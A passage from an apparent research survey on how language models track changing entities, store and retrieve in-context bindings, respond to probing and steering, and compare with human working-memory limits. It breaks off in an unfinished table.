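Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. It worked less often on the third kind, where the model also has to account for the order of the two operations. The larger model almost always accounted for the order without help.

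### Overwriting the same fact

The simplest update replaces one value with another, such as a new blood pressure reading in a patient's log. *Unable to Forget*, by Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun, tests this with a stream of key-value entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream contains 46 keys, each with 3 to 400 successive values in the main experiment, and the model must give the latest value of every key.

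A repeated key removes the main advantage of lookup by name, since "visual art" matches all its entries equally well. The model needs an order signal to pick the last one. It also can't mark an old value as outdated where it first appeared, because the state at "Pollock" can't reflect later text.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per key, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. If a model dropped from 90% to 80% between 10 and 20 values, it would reach 70% at 40 values. With 400 values per key, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero.

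Accuracy declined gradually only when Wang and Sun mixed entries for different keys. When they listed all the values of one key before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

The errors changed as values accumulated:

- With few values, the model mostly gave one that came just before the latest.
- With more, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream.
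- With the most, many answers were values that had never appeared, while others were among the key's first few.

Telling the model to forget a key's earlier values hardly helped, and its wrong answers then tended to be values from just before that instruction. A fake exchange in the prompt, in which a user asks for the current values and an assistant answers, helped much more. With it, Gemini Flash 2.0 did as well at 150 values per key as it did at 30–45 without it.

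Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models and also asked for the first value of each key. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per key to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value stayed near its ceiling up to 50 values and was still 25% at 300. Both questions used the same texts, so text length can't explain this difference.

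In their results with 200 or more values, accuracy on the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5% in any one run, so a smooth average can hide a sudden failure. Model size didn't significantly predict resistance to old values, though it had in *Unable to Forget*. Of the errors, 56% were earlier values of the same key, and most of the rest were missing answers. Only 0.2% were invented values and 0.7% were values from the wrong key, so a difference in how errors were sorted doesn't explain why Wang and Sun found so many invented values.

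The failure isn't universal either. Chattaraj and Raj score each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values per key on a logarithmic scale. When asked for the latest value, Claude 4.5 Opus scored about 91% of the maximum and OpenAI's o1 about 12%. To score that low, o1 must have averaged at most about 50% accuracy between 3 and 10 values per key. With so few old values to interfere, the cause may be something else, such as a misread instruction.

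### Which load causes the decline?

"More updates" can mean more entities, more changes to the entity in the question or more changes to other entities. The boxes benchmark fixes the number of boxes and reports the changes to one of them. But a box can have seven operations only in a text with at least seven, so the texts with the most changes to that box also tend to be longer. Wang and Sun varied the loads in three experiments, which also differ in how many values the model has to report:

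| What they increased | Keys in the text | Values per key | Updates to keys outside the question | Keys in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values per key | 46 | 3–400 | none | 46 |
| Keys in the text | 1–46 | 125 or 350 | none | all, so 1–46 |
| Keys in the question | 46 | 125 or 350 | fewer as the question grows | 1–46 |

Updates to unrelated keys seem to do little harm. When the question covers two keys, the text in the second row contains only those two, while the text in the third row also contains thousands of updates to 44 others. The accuracy curves for the two rows were nearly the same.

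A key's own old values aren't enough to cause failure either. Llama 4 Maverick, which failed when asked about 46 keys, answered almost perfectly when asked about two, even though each had at least 125 values. Wang and Sun conclude that all these loads draw on one limited resource, but there are simpler possible explanations. The prompt named the relevant keys before the stream began, and a model may be able to mark updates to two keys as it reads but not to 46. A longer answer also means the model has to keep track of its place in more text. Naming all 46 keys at the start and asking for only one at the end would separate these explanations.

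The size of the values matters too. With 20 values per key, lengthening each value from one word to ten brought every model below 40%.

### Why the number of layers matters

A new blood pressure replaces the old one without depending on it. In the example with two moves, the contents of Box B depend on what was in Box C, which depend in turn on what was in Box A. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, derive how many attention layers a transformer needs to follow such a chain:

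minimum number of layers = ⌈log₂(*D* + 1)⌉

*D* is the number of links in the longest chain, and the brackets mean rounding up. The proof assumes that a layer can connect two states only if one directly depends on the other or if earlier layers have already connected the states in between. Each state starts with a link only to the one before it, so after one layer it covers two states, including itself. In the next layer, it can draw on a state that already covers two, which makes four, and the number doubles with each further layer. The two moves need two layers, seven dependent changes need three, and twelve need four.

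To test the formula, Fagnou and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 128 numbers in 16 blocks, where each number after the first block pointed to a place in the block before. The longest chain had 15 links, so the formula gives four layers. Accuracy was about 50% with one layer, 78% with two and 91% with three, and it took four to five layers to reach 100%. They then changed the attention step so that a single layer adds up paths of every length:

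*A* + *γA*² + *γ*²*A*³ + ...

*A* is the table of attention weights, *A*² gives the two-step paths, and *γ* is a number below 1 that keeps the sum finite. One layer of this kind solved the task, so the ordinary one-layer model's difficulty was in following the chain.

Transformers can learn to shorten such chains by combining changes before applying them to the starting state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models trained to compose permutations, which rearrange a fixed set of items. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary of that work in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), these models use *associative scans*. Suppose one instruction swaps the contents of boxes A and B, and the next swaps B and C. Together they send A's contents to C, B's to A and C's to B, whatever the boxes hold. A model can combine the first and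 second swaps while it combines the third and fourth, and then merge the two results. Eight swaps take three rounds this way instead of eight steps.

Tang and co-workers found no sign of such step-by-step processing in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B on the boxes task. If the layers applied the operations in order, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they weren't. The researchers suspect the models don't need to work step by step because the operations name the objects. When a sentence names the apple, attention can go straight to it, so the assumption behind the layer formula no longer holds.

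Depth therefore explains only some of the failures. By the formula, seven operations require at most three layers. Llama-3.1-70B has many more, yet it was right only 57% of the time. Overwriting involves no chain, so the formula sets no minimum number of layers for it. The models in *Unable to Forget* fail because they can't select the right entry among many similar ones.

### What written-out reasoning changes

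A model that writes out its reasoning can write down what every box contains after each move. The next step then requires only the latest written state and one operation, so a long chain of moves no longer needs many layers. But this produces more text and more chances for error. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets twelve steps in a row right 89% of the time.

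Writing out intermediate states may have a second benefit, which Tang and co-workers suggest but did not test. In CodeLlama-13B, the information at a box's label about what an operation did to that box weakened as operations accumulated. Writing out the states would shorten the stretch of text over which this information has to last.

Written reasoning has helped less with overwriting. Wang and Sun compared four pairs of models with and without it, and the reasoning model did better in only one pair. Beyond about 100 values per key, the reasoning models often reached their output limit. Chattaraj and Raj found that reasoning models were better than others at recalling the first value but not the latest. This makes sense if the difficulty is in selecting the right value, because the old values remain in the text and the model still has to avoid them at each lookup.

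This may have changed since. OpenAI reports high scores for GPT-6 Astra on conversations with eight identical requests, where the model must also choose between similar entries by their order. But that test has only eight competing entries, not hundreds.

### Short stories and small models

The August 2026 study by Drożdż and Heilbron gives a much more favourable picture. They generated short stories in which someone tidies a room, puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there and moves things around. The stories range in difficulty from one object in one place to four objects and four places. The question is always where one object ends up.

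They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion, and two models with about 70 billion. In the *explicit* task, the model or person had to name the place. The *implicit* task had two possible continuations of the story, so guessing would be right half the time. People chose one, and a model was right if it gave the correct continuation a higher probability.

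The human baseline came from 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task. The rest averaged 75.3% on the explicit task and 79.3% on the implicit one, and they did worse on more complex stories. Pythia's score on the implicit task rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. The two largest models were nearly perfect at every level of complexity that the participants saw.

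The result for the 410-million-parameter model applies only to choosing between two continuations. Base models, which have no training in following instructions, scored at or below chance when they had to name the place. Even the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters scored only 55.3%. The boxes benchmark is stricter than either task because the model must list everything in a box and gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

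The stories also require less tracking. In the published examples, an object moves at most once after it is first placed, and the last clause that places or moves it gives its final location. A model can therefore answer by finding that clause, as in the version of the box example that names the apple. In some examples, the wrong continuation mentions a place that isn't in the story, so a model could reject it without tracking anything.

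When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words or with improbable things such as a volcano, accuracy stayed within three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where keys and books usually go. They suggest that the boxes benchmark made tracking look harder than it is because its texts resemble computer programs. Their comparison can't test this, because the stories differ from the boxes in the question, the scoring and the number of moves as well as in style. To isolate the effect of style, researchers could present the same sequence of moves as a story and as a list of box operations, then ask the same question after each.

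## When an answer is wrong, is the binding missing or unused?

A model that gives Tim the wrong drink may never have linked Tim to tea, or it may have made the link and failed to use it. The first failure can be fixed only by supplying the fact again, while the second might be repairable inside the model. Recall scores can't tell them apart, as *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* shows with a simple formula:

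recall = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *s* × *a*

Here *s* is the probability that the model retains the binding, *a* is the probability that it can access a binding it has retained, and *b* is the chance of guessing right when either step fails. If *b* is 4%, a recall of 52% means that *s* × *a* is one half. The model could have lost half the bindings and accessed all the others, or retained all of them and accessed only half. The same ambiguity exists at every load, so either explanation could fit a whole recall curve, including its K50.

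A transformer can attend to the hidden states at the list's tokens until it answers. If a probe finds the right answer in the last token's state, the model retrieved the answer and failed afterward. If the probe doesn't find it, the model may have failed either to form the binding or to retrieve it.

### The right pair behind a wrong answer

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) looked for the right answer inside models that had just given a wrong one. Their texts have the same "entity: task" format as the capacity tests, with eight pairs and 64 random tokens before the question. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

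For each run, they split 600 texts into three sets of 200. They trained linear probes on the first set to predict the right task from the last-token state, chose the best layer on the second, and measured all results on the third. Choosing the layer on the same texts used to measure the results would have inflated the scores.

When the models answered incorrectly, the probe identified the right task 32% of the time on average. Picking one of the eight listed tasks at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so the probe beat chance by 19.6 percentage points (confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few errors. Results for individual models ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B.

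A probe could beat guessing by predicting the most recent task, without any information about who has it. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight entities in turn. A probe whose predictions didn't depend on the question would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probes beat that level in 15 of the 16 models, by 0.371 on average, so their predictions depend on which entity the question names.

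This control includes questions that the model answers correctly, which makes another comparison possible. A probe can do well on errors without reading the state any better than the model does. Suppose the state fits two tasks equally well, and the model and the probe each pick one of the two at random. Both are right half the time. On the model's errors the probe is still right half the time, four times the baseline, although the state contains nothing more to use. It therefore matters whether the probe also beats the model overall:

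| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe, all eight questions per list | Probe, model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9% | 71.4% | 63.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 37.4% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 75.2% | 65.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 74.6% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 51.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3% | 21.3% | 13.8% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the last-token state clearly contains information that the model's answers don't reflect. In the last three models, the probe does no better than the model overall, so the answers it gets right when the model is wrong may be little more than second guesses. The probe's five largest leads over the model are all in older families (Pythia, OPT and GPT-Neo), which makes this weak evidence about current models. The probe also had an advantage over the models because it learned from 400 labelled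 examples of the task.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe to change the model's answer. These texts had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they edited the last-token state at one layer:

new state = old state + ½ × length of old state × direction

The direction is a unit vector pointing from the average state for the task the model chose to the average state for the task the probe predicted. When the two tasks are the same, the edit leaves the state unchanged. The edit therefore doesn't need the correct label for the text in question.

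The edit raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 28.0). Gains ranged from 43 points in Pythia-1.4B (from 32% to 75%) to less than one point in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89%. The edit corrected 10–67% of wrong answers, compared with 2–18% for a random direction of the same size. It also made 3–36% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

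When the researchers used the correct label as the target, the edit repaired at least 88% of errors in six models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. A better probe wouldn't help much in that model, because the edited state has little effect on the answer. A separate implementation, which did not tune the layer and strength for each model, repaired only 25–59% of errors in four Pythia models and at most 19% in four others.

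The edit writes the probe's answer into the model's state, so accuracy should rise wherever the probe is right more often than the model. Printing the probe's answer directly might raise accuracy as much. The experiment shows that the later layers can act on the edited direction, but the unedited model may use a different one.

Steering can also fail when a probe works very well. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a clinical task in which a probe ranked a hazardous case above a benign one 98.2% of the time. The most successful steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, and made 4 of 65 correct detections wrong. The task depends on medical knowledge rather than on pairs in the prompt, so this failure doesn't contradict the binding result, but it does make generalising from that result risky.

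Even for binding, the result seems limited to facts that stay fixed. When a later instruction overwrote a task, or a task applied only in part of the text, the probe did little better than guessing on the model's errors. Telling the model that later instructions overwrite earlier ones didn't raise its accuracy. A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), reports that on the boxes task a probe read the original statement with 54–87% accuracy but the updated state with at most 29%. That the model has the right answer but doesn't use it is therefore a poor explanation for failures to track changes, because in those cases the probe mostly finds the old fact.

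### Does the information get lost before the output?

If a probe can read the right answer and the model still gives a wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that the information disappears on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a counterexample that this doesn't follow. Applied to two drinks, it looks like this:

| Right answer | Logit of "ale" | Logit of "jam" |
|---|---|---|
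| ale | 0 | −2 |
| jam | 0 | −1 |

The model always answers "ale" because that logit is always higher, but the right answer can always be read from the logit of "jam". A probe of the internal state could therefore be right on every error, but so could a probe of the logits. The information is all still there, but the evidence for "jam" is too weak to overcome the model's fixed preference for "ale".

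To test for a real loss, they trained one decoder on the final state of Pythia-1.4B and another on its 25 task logits, then compared them on 193 errors from prompts with new wording. The state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, and the two did not differ detectably on a more sensitive measure of fit. Guessing among six pairs gives 16.7%, so neither decoder had learned anything that carried over to the new wording, and the test had little chance of finding a loss even if there was one.

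Probes trained and tested on the same wording did far better. In another set of 272 errors by the same model, a probe at the best layer identified the right task 225 times. In 147 of those, the model gave that task a probability below one in six. In the set of 193 errors, the right task had the second-highest logit 43 times, roughly what a random ranking of the five other listed tasks would give. So near ties between two tasks don't explain most of this model's errors.

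Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Each of their texts assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler after each, and then asks for the KEY1 word. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe of the final layer recovered the correct one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler and 39% with 512. They compare these figures with a chance rate of 2%, because there are about 50 candidate words. That baseline is too low, since only a few of the candidates occur in any one text. The question is also always about KEY1, so a probe could succeed by identifying the first value. Varying which key the question asks about, as in *Legible Failures*, would rule this out.

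Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct pair every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Repetition would work whether the original binding was missing or unused, so this result can't be used to tell which it was.

### Two slots on one token

Information can also go unused when the model answers correctly. In *Slot Machines*, Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey studied whether the state at one token can describe two entities at once. They described eight characters to Qwen3-32B in four sentences each, with each description implying one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. At every full stop, they recorded the state in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

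An ordinary probe assumes that "Alice is brave" looks the same wherever the model represents it. Their *multi-slot probe* allows it to look different at Alice's tokens and at the tokens of the character who comes next. It has several linear classifiers, called slots, and for each character a router that decides how much to rely on each slot at a given token:

trait scores for a character = sum over slots of (router's weight × slot's trait scores)

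The probe has to name the trait of every character described so far. Training does not assign a role to any slot. Accuracy rose from 30% with one slot to 47% with two and 56% with four. One slot came to read the trait of the character being described, and another came to read the previous character's trait. The traits of earlier characters were much harder to read, except for the first character's.

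The two main slots use nearly orthogonal directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. The state at Bob's tokens can therefore contain both Alice's trait and Bob's without the two getting mixed up. This may be why, in the control from *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a probe at one object's token could read the other object's colours.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested what the model does with the previous-entity slot by using interchange interventions on lists of six characters, which included the sentences "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." For the question "Who came after Alice?", they made a second text in which Alice and Carol trade places, so that David comes after Alice. They copied only the states at Bob's and David's sentences into the original run. Those sentences are identical in both texts but follow different entities. The model's scores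 shifted from Bob towards David. The effect was larger for keys than for values, which suggests that the slot helps attention find the right sentence.

The same slot had no such effect when the question was about a trait. To make the model report that someone was tall, the researchers had to patch Alice's own sentence. Patching Bob's sentence, where a probe can also read Alice's trait, changed almost nothing. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character. So whether the model uses the information in the previous-entity slot depends on the question. It uses that information to track the characters' order and, in a separate steering experiment, to detect that two neighbours have opposite traits.

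The model can get the trait from Alice's own tokens, so leaving the other copy unused doesn't cause an error. These experiments show that information can be readable but unused, but they don't explain any errors.

### Two bindings on one token

Bogdan and Lindsey next looked for sentences in which the copy at a separate token isn't available, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Attention runs only backwards, so the links from the food to Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming can form only at "food" or later. The models had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" with their next token, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

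There are four such questions for each pair of sentences, and guessing between the two objects gives 50%. A score of 75% may sound like partial success, but a model can reach it with a single binding per object. If it links food only to Bob's consuming and drinks only to Alice's consuming, it answers both questions about consuming correctly and guesses on the two about preparing:

(100% + 100% + 50% + 50%) / 4 = 75%

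Only a score clearly above 75% is evidence that the model can retrieve both bindings.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each binding had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each binding can form at a different name.

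These controls support a limit on bindings per token, though grammar could also contribute. "Alice prepares" can stand without an object, so a model might read only Bob's verb as applying to the food. The passive version doesn't allow that reading. The test also measures only answers, so it can't distinguish missing bindings from unused ones. A probe at "food" could show whether the open models represent both bindings there.

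Outsiders can't inspect the two successful models, so it isn't known how they do it. They might store two combined labels at the object, such as "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes", or store one binding at the object and the other at the full stop after it. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem more easily by restating the sentence as two.

### How much of the limit lies in readout?

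The averages from *Legible Failures* allow a rough estimate for static lists. If the probe is right whenever the answer is readable and otherwise guesses among the eight tasks, the readable share of errors is

(0.321 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.22

By this calculation, the right answer is readable at the final token in about a fifth of the errors. The share is about 60% in OPT-1.3B and zero in the weakest models. These estimates could be too high, because a probe can also succeed by picking the other of two equally plausible tasks. They could also be too low, because information can be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

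The remaining errors may occur even when the model has stored the binding. In short lists of full sentences, models with a blurred order signal still answer almost every question correctly by using the name or the pointer, so the bindings must be present in their representations of the list. When such a lookup fails, the answer may never reach the final token, and a probe there would find nothing even though the pair is still stored in the representation of the list.

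Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information it finds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth were often not the ones that changed the model's behaviour. Only an intervention can show which information the model uses, and it has to target the computation the model normally uses to reach the answer.

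To diagnose errors in long lists, researchers could take a run in which the model fails and replace the last-token state just before retrieval, which carries the lookup signal, with the state from a successful run with the same queried name at the same place in the list. If the answer becomes correct, the model had stored the binding and the lookup was at fault. If it stays wrong, the fault is more likely in the states of the list or in the steps after retrieval, and a probe at the final token could tell these two apart.

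## Do these limits resemble human working memory?

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and work with it, as when someone remembers a phone number while looking for a pen. George Miller suggested that people can hold only about seven *chunks*, units such as a word or a familiar date. Many psychologists now attribute the limit to attention rather than to the size of a memory store, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. Language models also make more errors as lists grow, and several groups have asked whether their limit is of the same kind.

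### Three accounts of the human limit

*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* outlines a long dispute between two accounts. On the *slots* account, memory has a fixed number of places, usually put at about four. Each slot holds one item precisely, and people guess when asked about an item that has no slot. With *k* slots and *n* items, ignoring lucky guesses,

share of items recalled = 1 if *n* ≤ *k*, and *k*/*n* if *n* > *k*

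Someone with four slots recalls all of four items, half of eight and a quarter of sixteen. The number recalled stays at four.

The *resource* account sets no maximum number of items. All items share a limited supply of memory, so people remember each one less precisely as more are added. As people have to remember the colours of more squares, they should more often report colours that are slightly off. Very imprecise answers look like guesses, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart.

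In the *interference* account, items in memory compete with or distort one another. *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* explains that in such models, loss depends on how many interfering items enter memory, not on how much time passes. When lists are the same length, recall should be better if the items are less alike, and wrong answers should often be other items from the list. Some psychologists argue that memories also decay with time, but they don't deny interference.

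*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) provides the closest human parallel to entity binding. People read lists of two to eight words, then tried to pick the word that had appeared at a given position. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing other words from the same list and very rarely by choosing words that weren't on it. List length impaired memory for where the words belonged, but not for which words had occurred. A model would show the same pattern if it remembered all the foods in a text but confused who loves which food.

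### The argument for a resemblance

The case rests on four similarities:

1. Recall falls as the load grows.
2. Items at the edges of a list have an advantage.
3. Wrong answers tend to come from neighbouring items.
4. Similar items interfere with each other.

All four concern behaviour, which different mechanisms could produce in people and models. Even if all four hold for both, showing that the limits are of the same kind would take further evidence.

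### Does recall fall in the same way?

The first comparisons used the *n-back* task, in which people see a stream of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters t, r, k, r, the last letter is a match. (Here *n* is a distance, not the number of entity groups.) Researchers measure performance by *d′*, which compares correct "match" answers with false alarms:

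*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a score of 0, and a 69% hit rate with a 31% false alarm rate gives a score of about 1.

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on an n-back task, with 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three distances. Its sensitivity (*d′*) dropped to about 1 at 3-back, and they concluded that its capacity was about three, strikingly similar to that of people. Their human data came from a 2010 experiment by Jaeggi and colleagues. The figure of three depends on their choice of *d′* = 1 as the threshold.

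Part of the decline came from models doing the wrong task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) used the same sequences but also made the models name the earlier letter. Qwen 1.5 14B was always right at 1-back but only 9% right at 2-back, where it kept naming the previous letter. Gemma 2 27B started 2-back correctly but gradually switched to 1-back as its errors accumulated. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% at 10-back. Its 10-back score rose to 72% when it was given worked examples of all the easier versions.

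Gong (2026) addresses this objection in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and supplied the correct answers to earlier letters so that errors couldn't accumulate. Median *d′* still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. The answers fitted a different distance better than the correct one in only 14 of 90 cases, so misunderstanding the task can't explain most of the decline.

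But the resemblance depends heavily on the task. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models a wider set of tests:

| Task | Accuracy of the six models | People (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

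People can typically repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards. A model can repeat 50 digits but still make errors on the 3-back task, which a single store with a few slots can't explain. To repeat digits, the model only has to find its current place and copy the next digit, which induction heads can help with. In the 3-back task, it has to pick out the letter three places back and ignore all the others.

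### Edges, neighbours and similar items

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, compared 112 people with three document search systems. In one part of the study, participants read lists of 20 sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park". After 30 seconds of arithmetic, they saw the name of each person in the list and typed the place. They recalled the place for 78% of first sentences, 52% of tenth sentences and 85% of last sentences.

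This is nearly the same task as the lists of people and foods. But gemma-2-2b-it answers almost every question correctly on lists of twenty groups, so its accuracy can't dip in the middle of the list as human recall does. Models show such a dip on some longer texts, but proposed causes such as the causal mask have no obvious counterpart in human memory.

The search systems in that study included Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which compares a vector for the query with a vector for each passage. DPR scored 89%, 61% and 68% at the same three positions. These results are inconclusive here because DPR finds documents that a language model can then read, so its scores don't measure how the model recalls facts from its prompt.

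People and models may also differ in whether older or newer material interferes more. Chattaraj and Raj note that when people are tested on pairs immediately after learning, new material tends to disrupt older material more than older material disrupts new. In their tests on models, the latest value of a key was harder to recall than the first. However, they add that extended earlier learning can reverse the human pattern, and a key with hundreds of old values may be such a case.

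Whether models confuse neighbouring items depends on the question. At 2-back, the models that Gong tested wrongly answered "match" for 79% of *lures*, letters that matched a neighbouring position instead of the one two back, and for only 4% of other non-matches. People make the same kind of error. But when Ravulapalli and Chadha asked for a task by its entity's name, wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance. The n-back task requires lookup by place, whereas a name gives the model another way to find the pair. The third similarity therefore holds for lookup by place but not for recall in general.

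For similar items, Guo and colleagues used the *fan effect*: the more facts people learn about someone, the worse they recognise any one of them. People studied 60 sentences and later had to distinguish them from recombined ones. Their accuracy fell from 91% for persons linked to one place to 72% for persons linked to four. DPR's fell from 94% to 58%. Guo and colleagues describe the decline as

*d′*(*f*) = *d′*(1) − slope · ln *f*

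where *f* is the number of linked facts. They report a slope of 0.41 for people and 0.67 for DPR, and conclude that people resist interference better.

This comparison has two problems. DPR had a harder task, because people judged complete sentences while DPR received only a person's name and had to rank one particular sentence first. If four sentences contain that name, the name alone doesn't determine which one is right. The reported slope also doesn't match people's *d′* scores, which fell from 2.84 to 1.67 between one and four facts and give a slope of 0.84 in this formula.

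*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports fan effects in language models, along with human-like sensitivity to list length and false memories of words that weren't in the list. This evidence, together with the models' difficulty with competing statements in the same format, makes the fourth similarity the best supported.

### What goes wrong inside the model?

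Similar errors can have different causes. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) drew on the theory that human working memory capacity depends on attention rather than storage. On the resulting *precision* account, the model makes errors because its attention spreads to letters next to the right one. On the rival *interference* account, the model attends to the right letter, but other letters still affect its decision.

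Gong tested these two explanations by looking at the attention heads that mattered most. When a model wrongly answered "no match", these heads had attended elsewhere in only 16% of cases at 2-back and 7% at 3-back. In the other cases, they gave the right letter's line at least as much attention as its neighbours.

On lure trials, the heads mostly attended to the lure, as expected if they search for the current letter. To reject a lure, the model has to use its distance from the current letter. A linear probe could read this distance almost perfectly at 2-back, and it correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had wrongly accepted as matches. Similarly, a probe can read some entity bindings that the model doesn't use.

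Gong then changed the models' internal states in several ways:

| Intervention, at 2-back to 4-back | Median change in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information of every earlier item except the right one | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the right item's letter information | −1.54 |

Halving the other letters' information helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and distance. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised *d′* at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the unmodified model's 2.42 at 2-back.

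These results are good evidence that competing letters cause errors, but weaker evidence about whether the problem is finding the right letter or using it. The intervention leaves only the right letter intact, so even a model that merely checked whether the current letter had occurred before would improve. The analysis of misses is more convincing on this point because it gives the model no such help.

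Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They report that varied pretrained models store several items in entangled representations and must suppress the irrelevant ones. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance in their experiments too. Gong repeated one version of that intervention and found a smaller median gain of 0.11.

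### Are these limits really comparable?

A transformer doesn't have to hold the list in a small store. Attention can reach every earlier token, so the model isn't forced to drop items after the fourth. The architecture alone doesn't impose the n-back limit either. Gong, and separately Xiong and colleagues, trained two-layer transformers that solved the task, and Gong's showed no decline up to 6-back.

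Language models also have no single capacity limit. Capacity differed at least eightfold across the open models in the sweep. Results also change with the wording and the kind of question. For example, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 10-back after seeing easier examples, which suggests a limit in how models find and use information rather than in how much they store. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* therefore treats working memory as a family of tasks and warns that a similar curve doesn't establish a human-like memory.

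In people, working memory also correlates with other abilities. Xiong and colleagues found that models with a larger capacity did better on standard benchmarks, but this may be because better-trained models tend to do better on most tests. De Langis and colleagues found that models with high memory spans didn't do well on tests of attention control and flexible thinking. All the models scored well below people on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning.

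Human limits may also be limits of retrieval. On interference accounts, people still have the items available, but the items compete when one is needed. Oberauer's participants knew which words had been in the list but chose the wrong one. If this account is right, a model's access to its whole text doesn't count against a resemblance, only against comparing the model to a person whose memory has a few slots.

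This reply works best for n-back and other tasks where many items fit the question almost equally well. Models and people still differ on simple recall, because a model can return to the original token for each of 50 digits, while a person can't reread the list. The reply also relies on one side of a dispute that psychologists haven't settled.

### What would show a true capacity limit?

If a model has a fixed capacity, the number of items it recalls (list length times accuracy) should level off as the list grows, even as accuracy keeps falling. *Unable to Forget* interprets the steady decline in its models' accuracy as evidence of a limited resource like human working memory. Growing interference would produce the same decline, so the decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

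The recall curves from the capacity tests allow a rough check. The number of pairs recalled beyond guessing is approximately *n* · *r*(*n*), where *r* is retained performance. For an invented K50 of 10, the smallest and largest values of the exponent *β* in the eleven fitted models give very different results:

| Pairs in the list | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed slots | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
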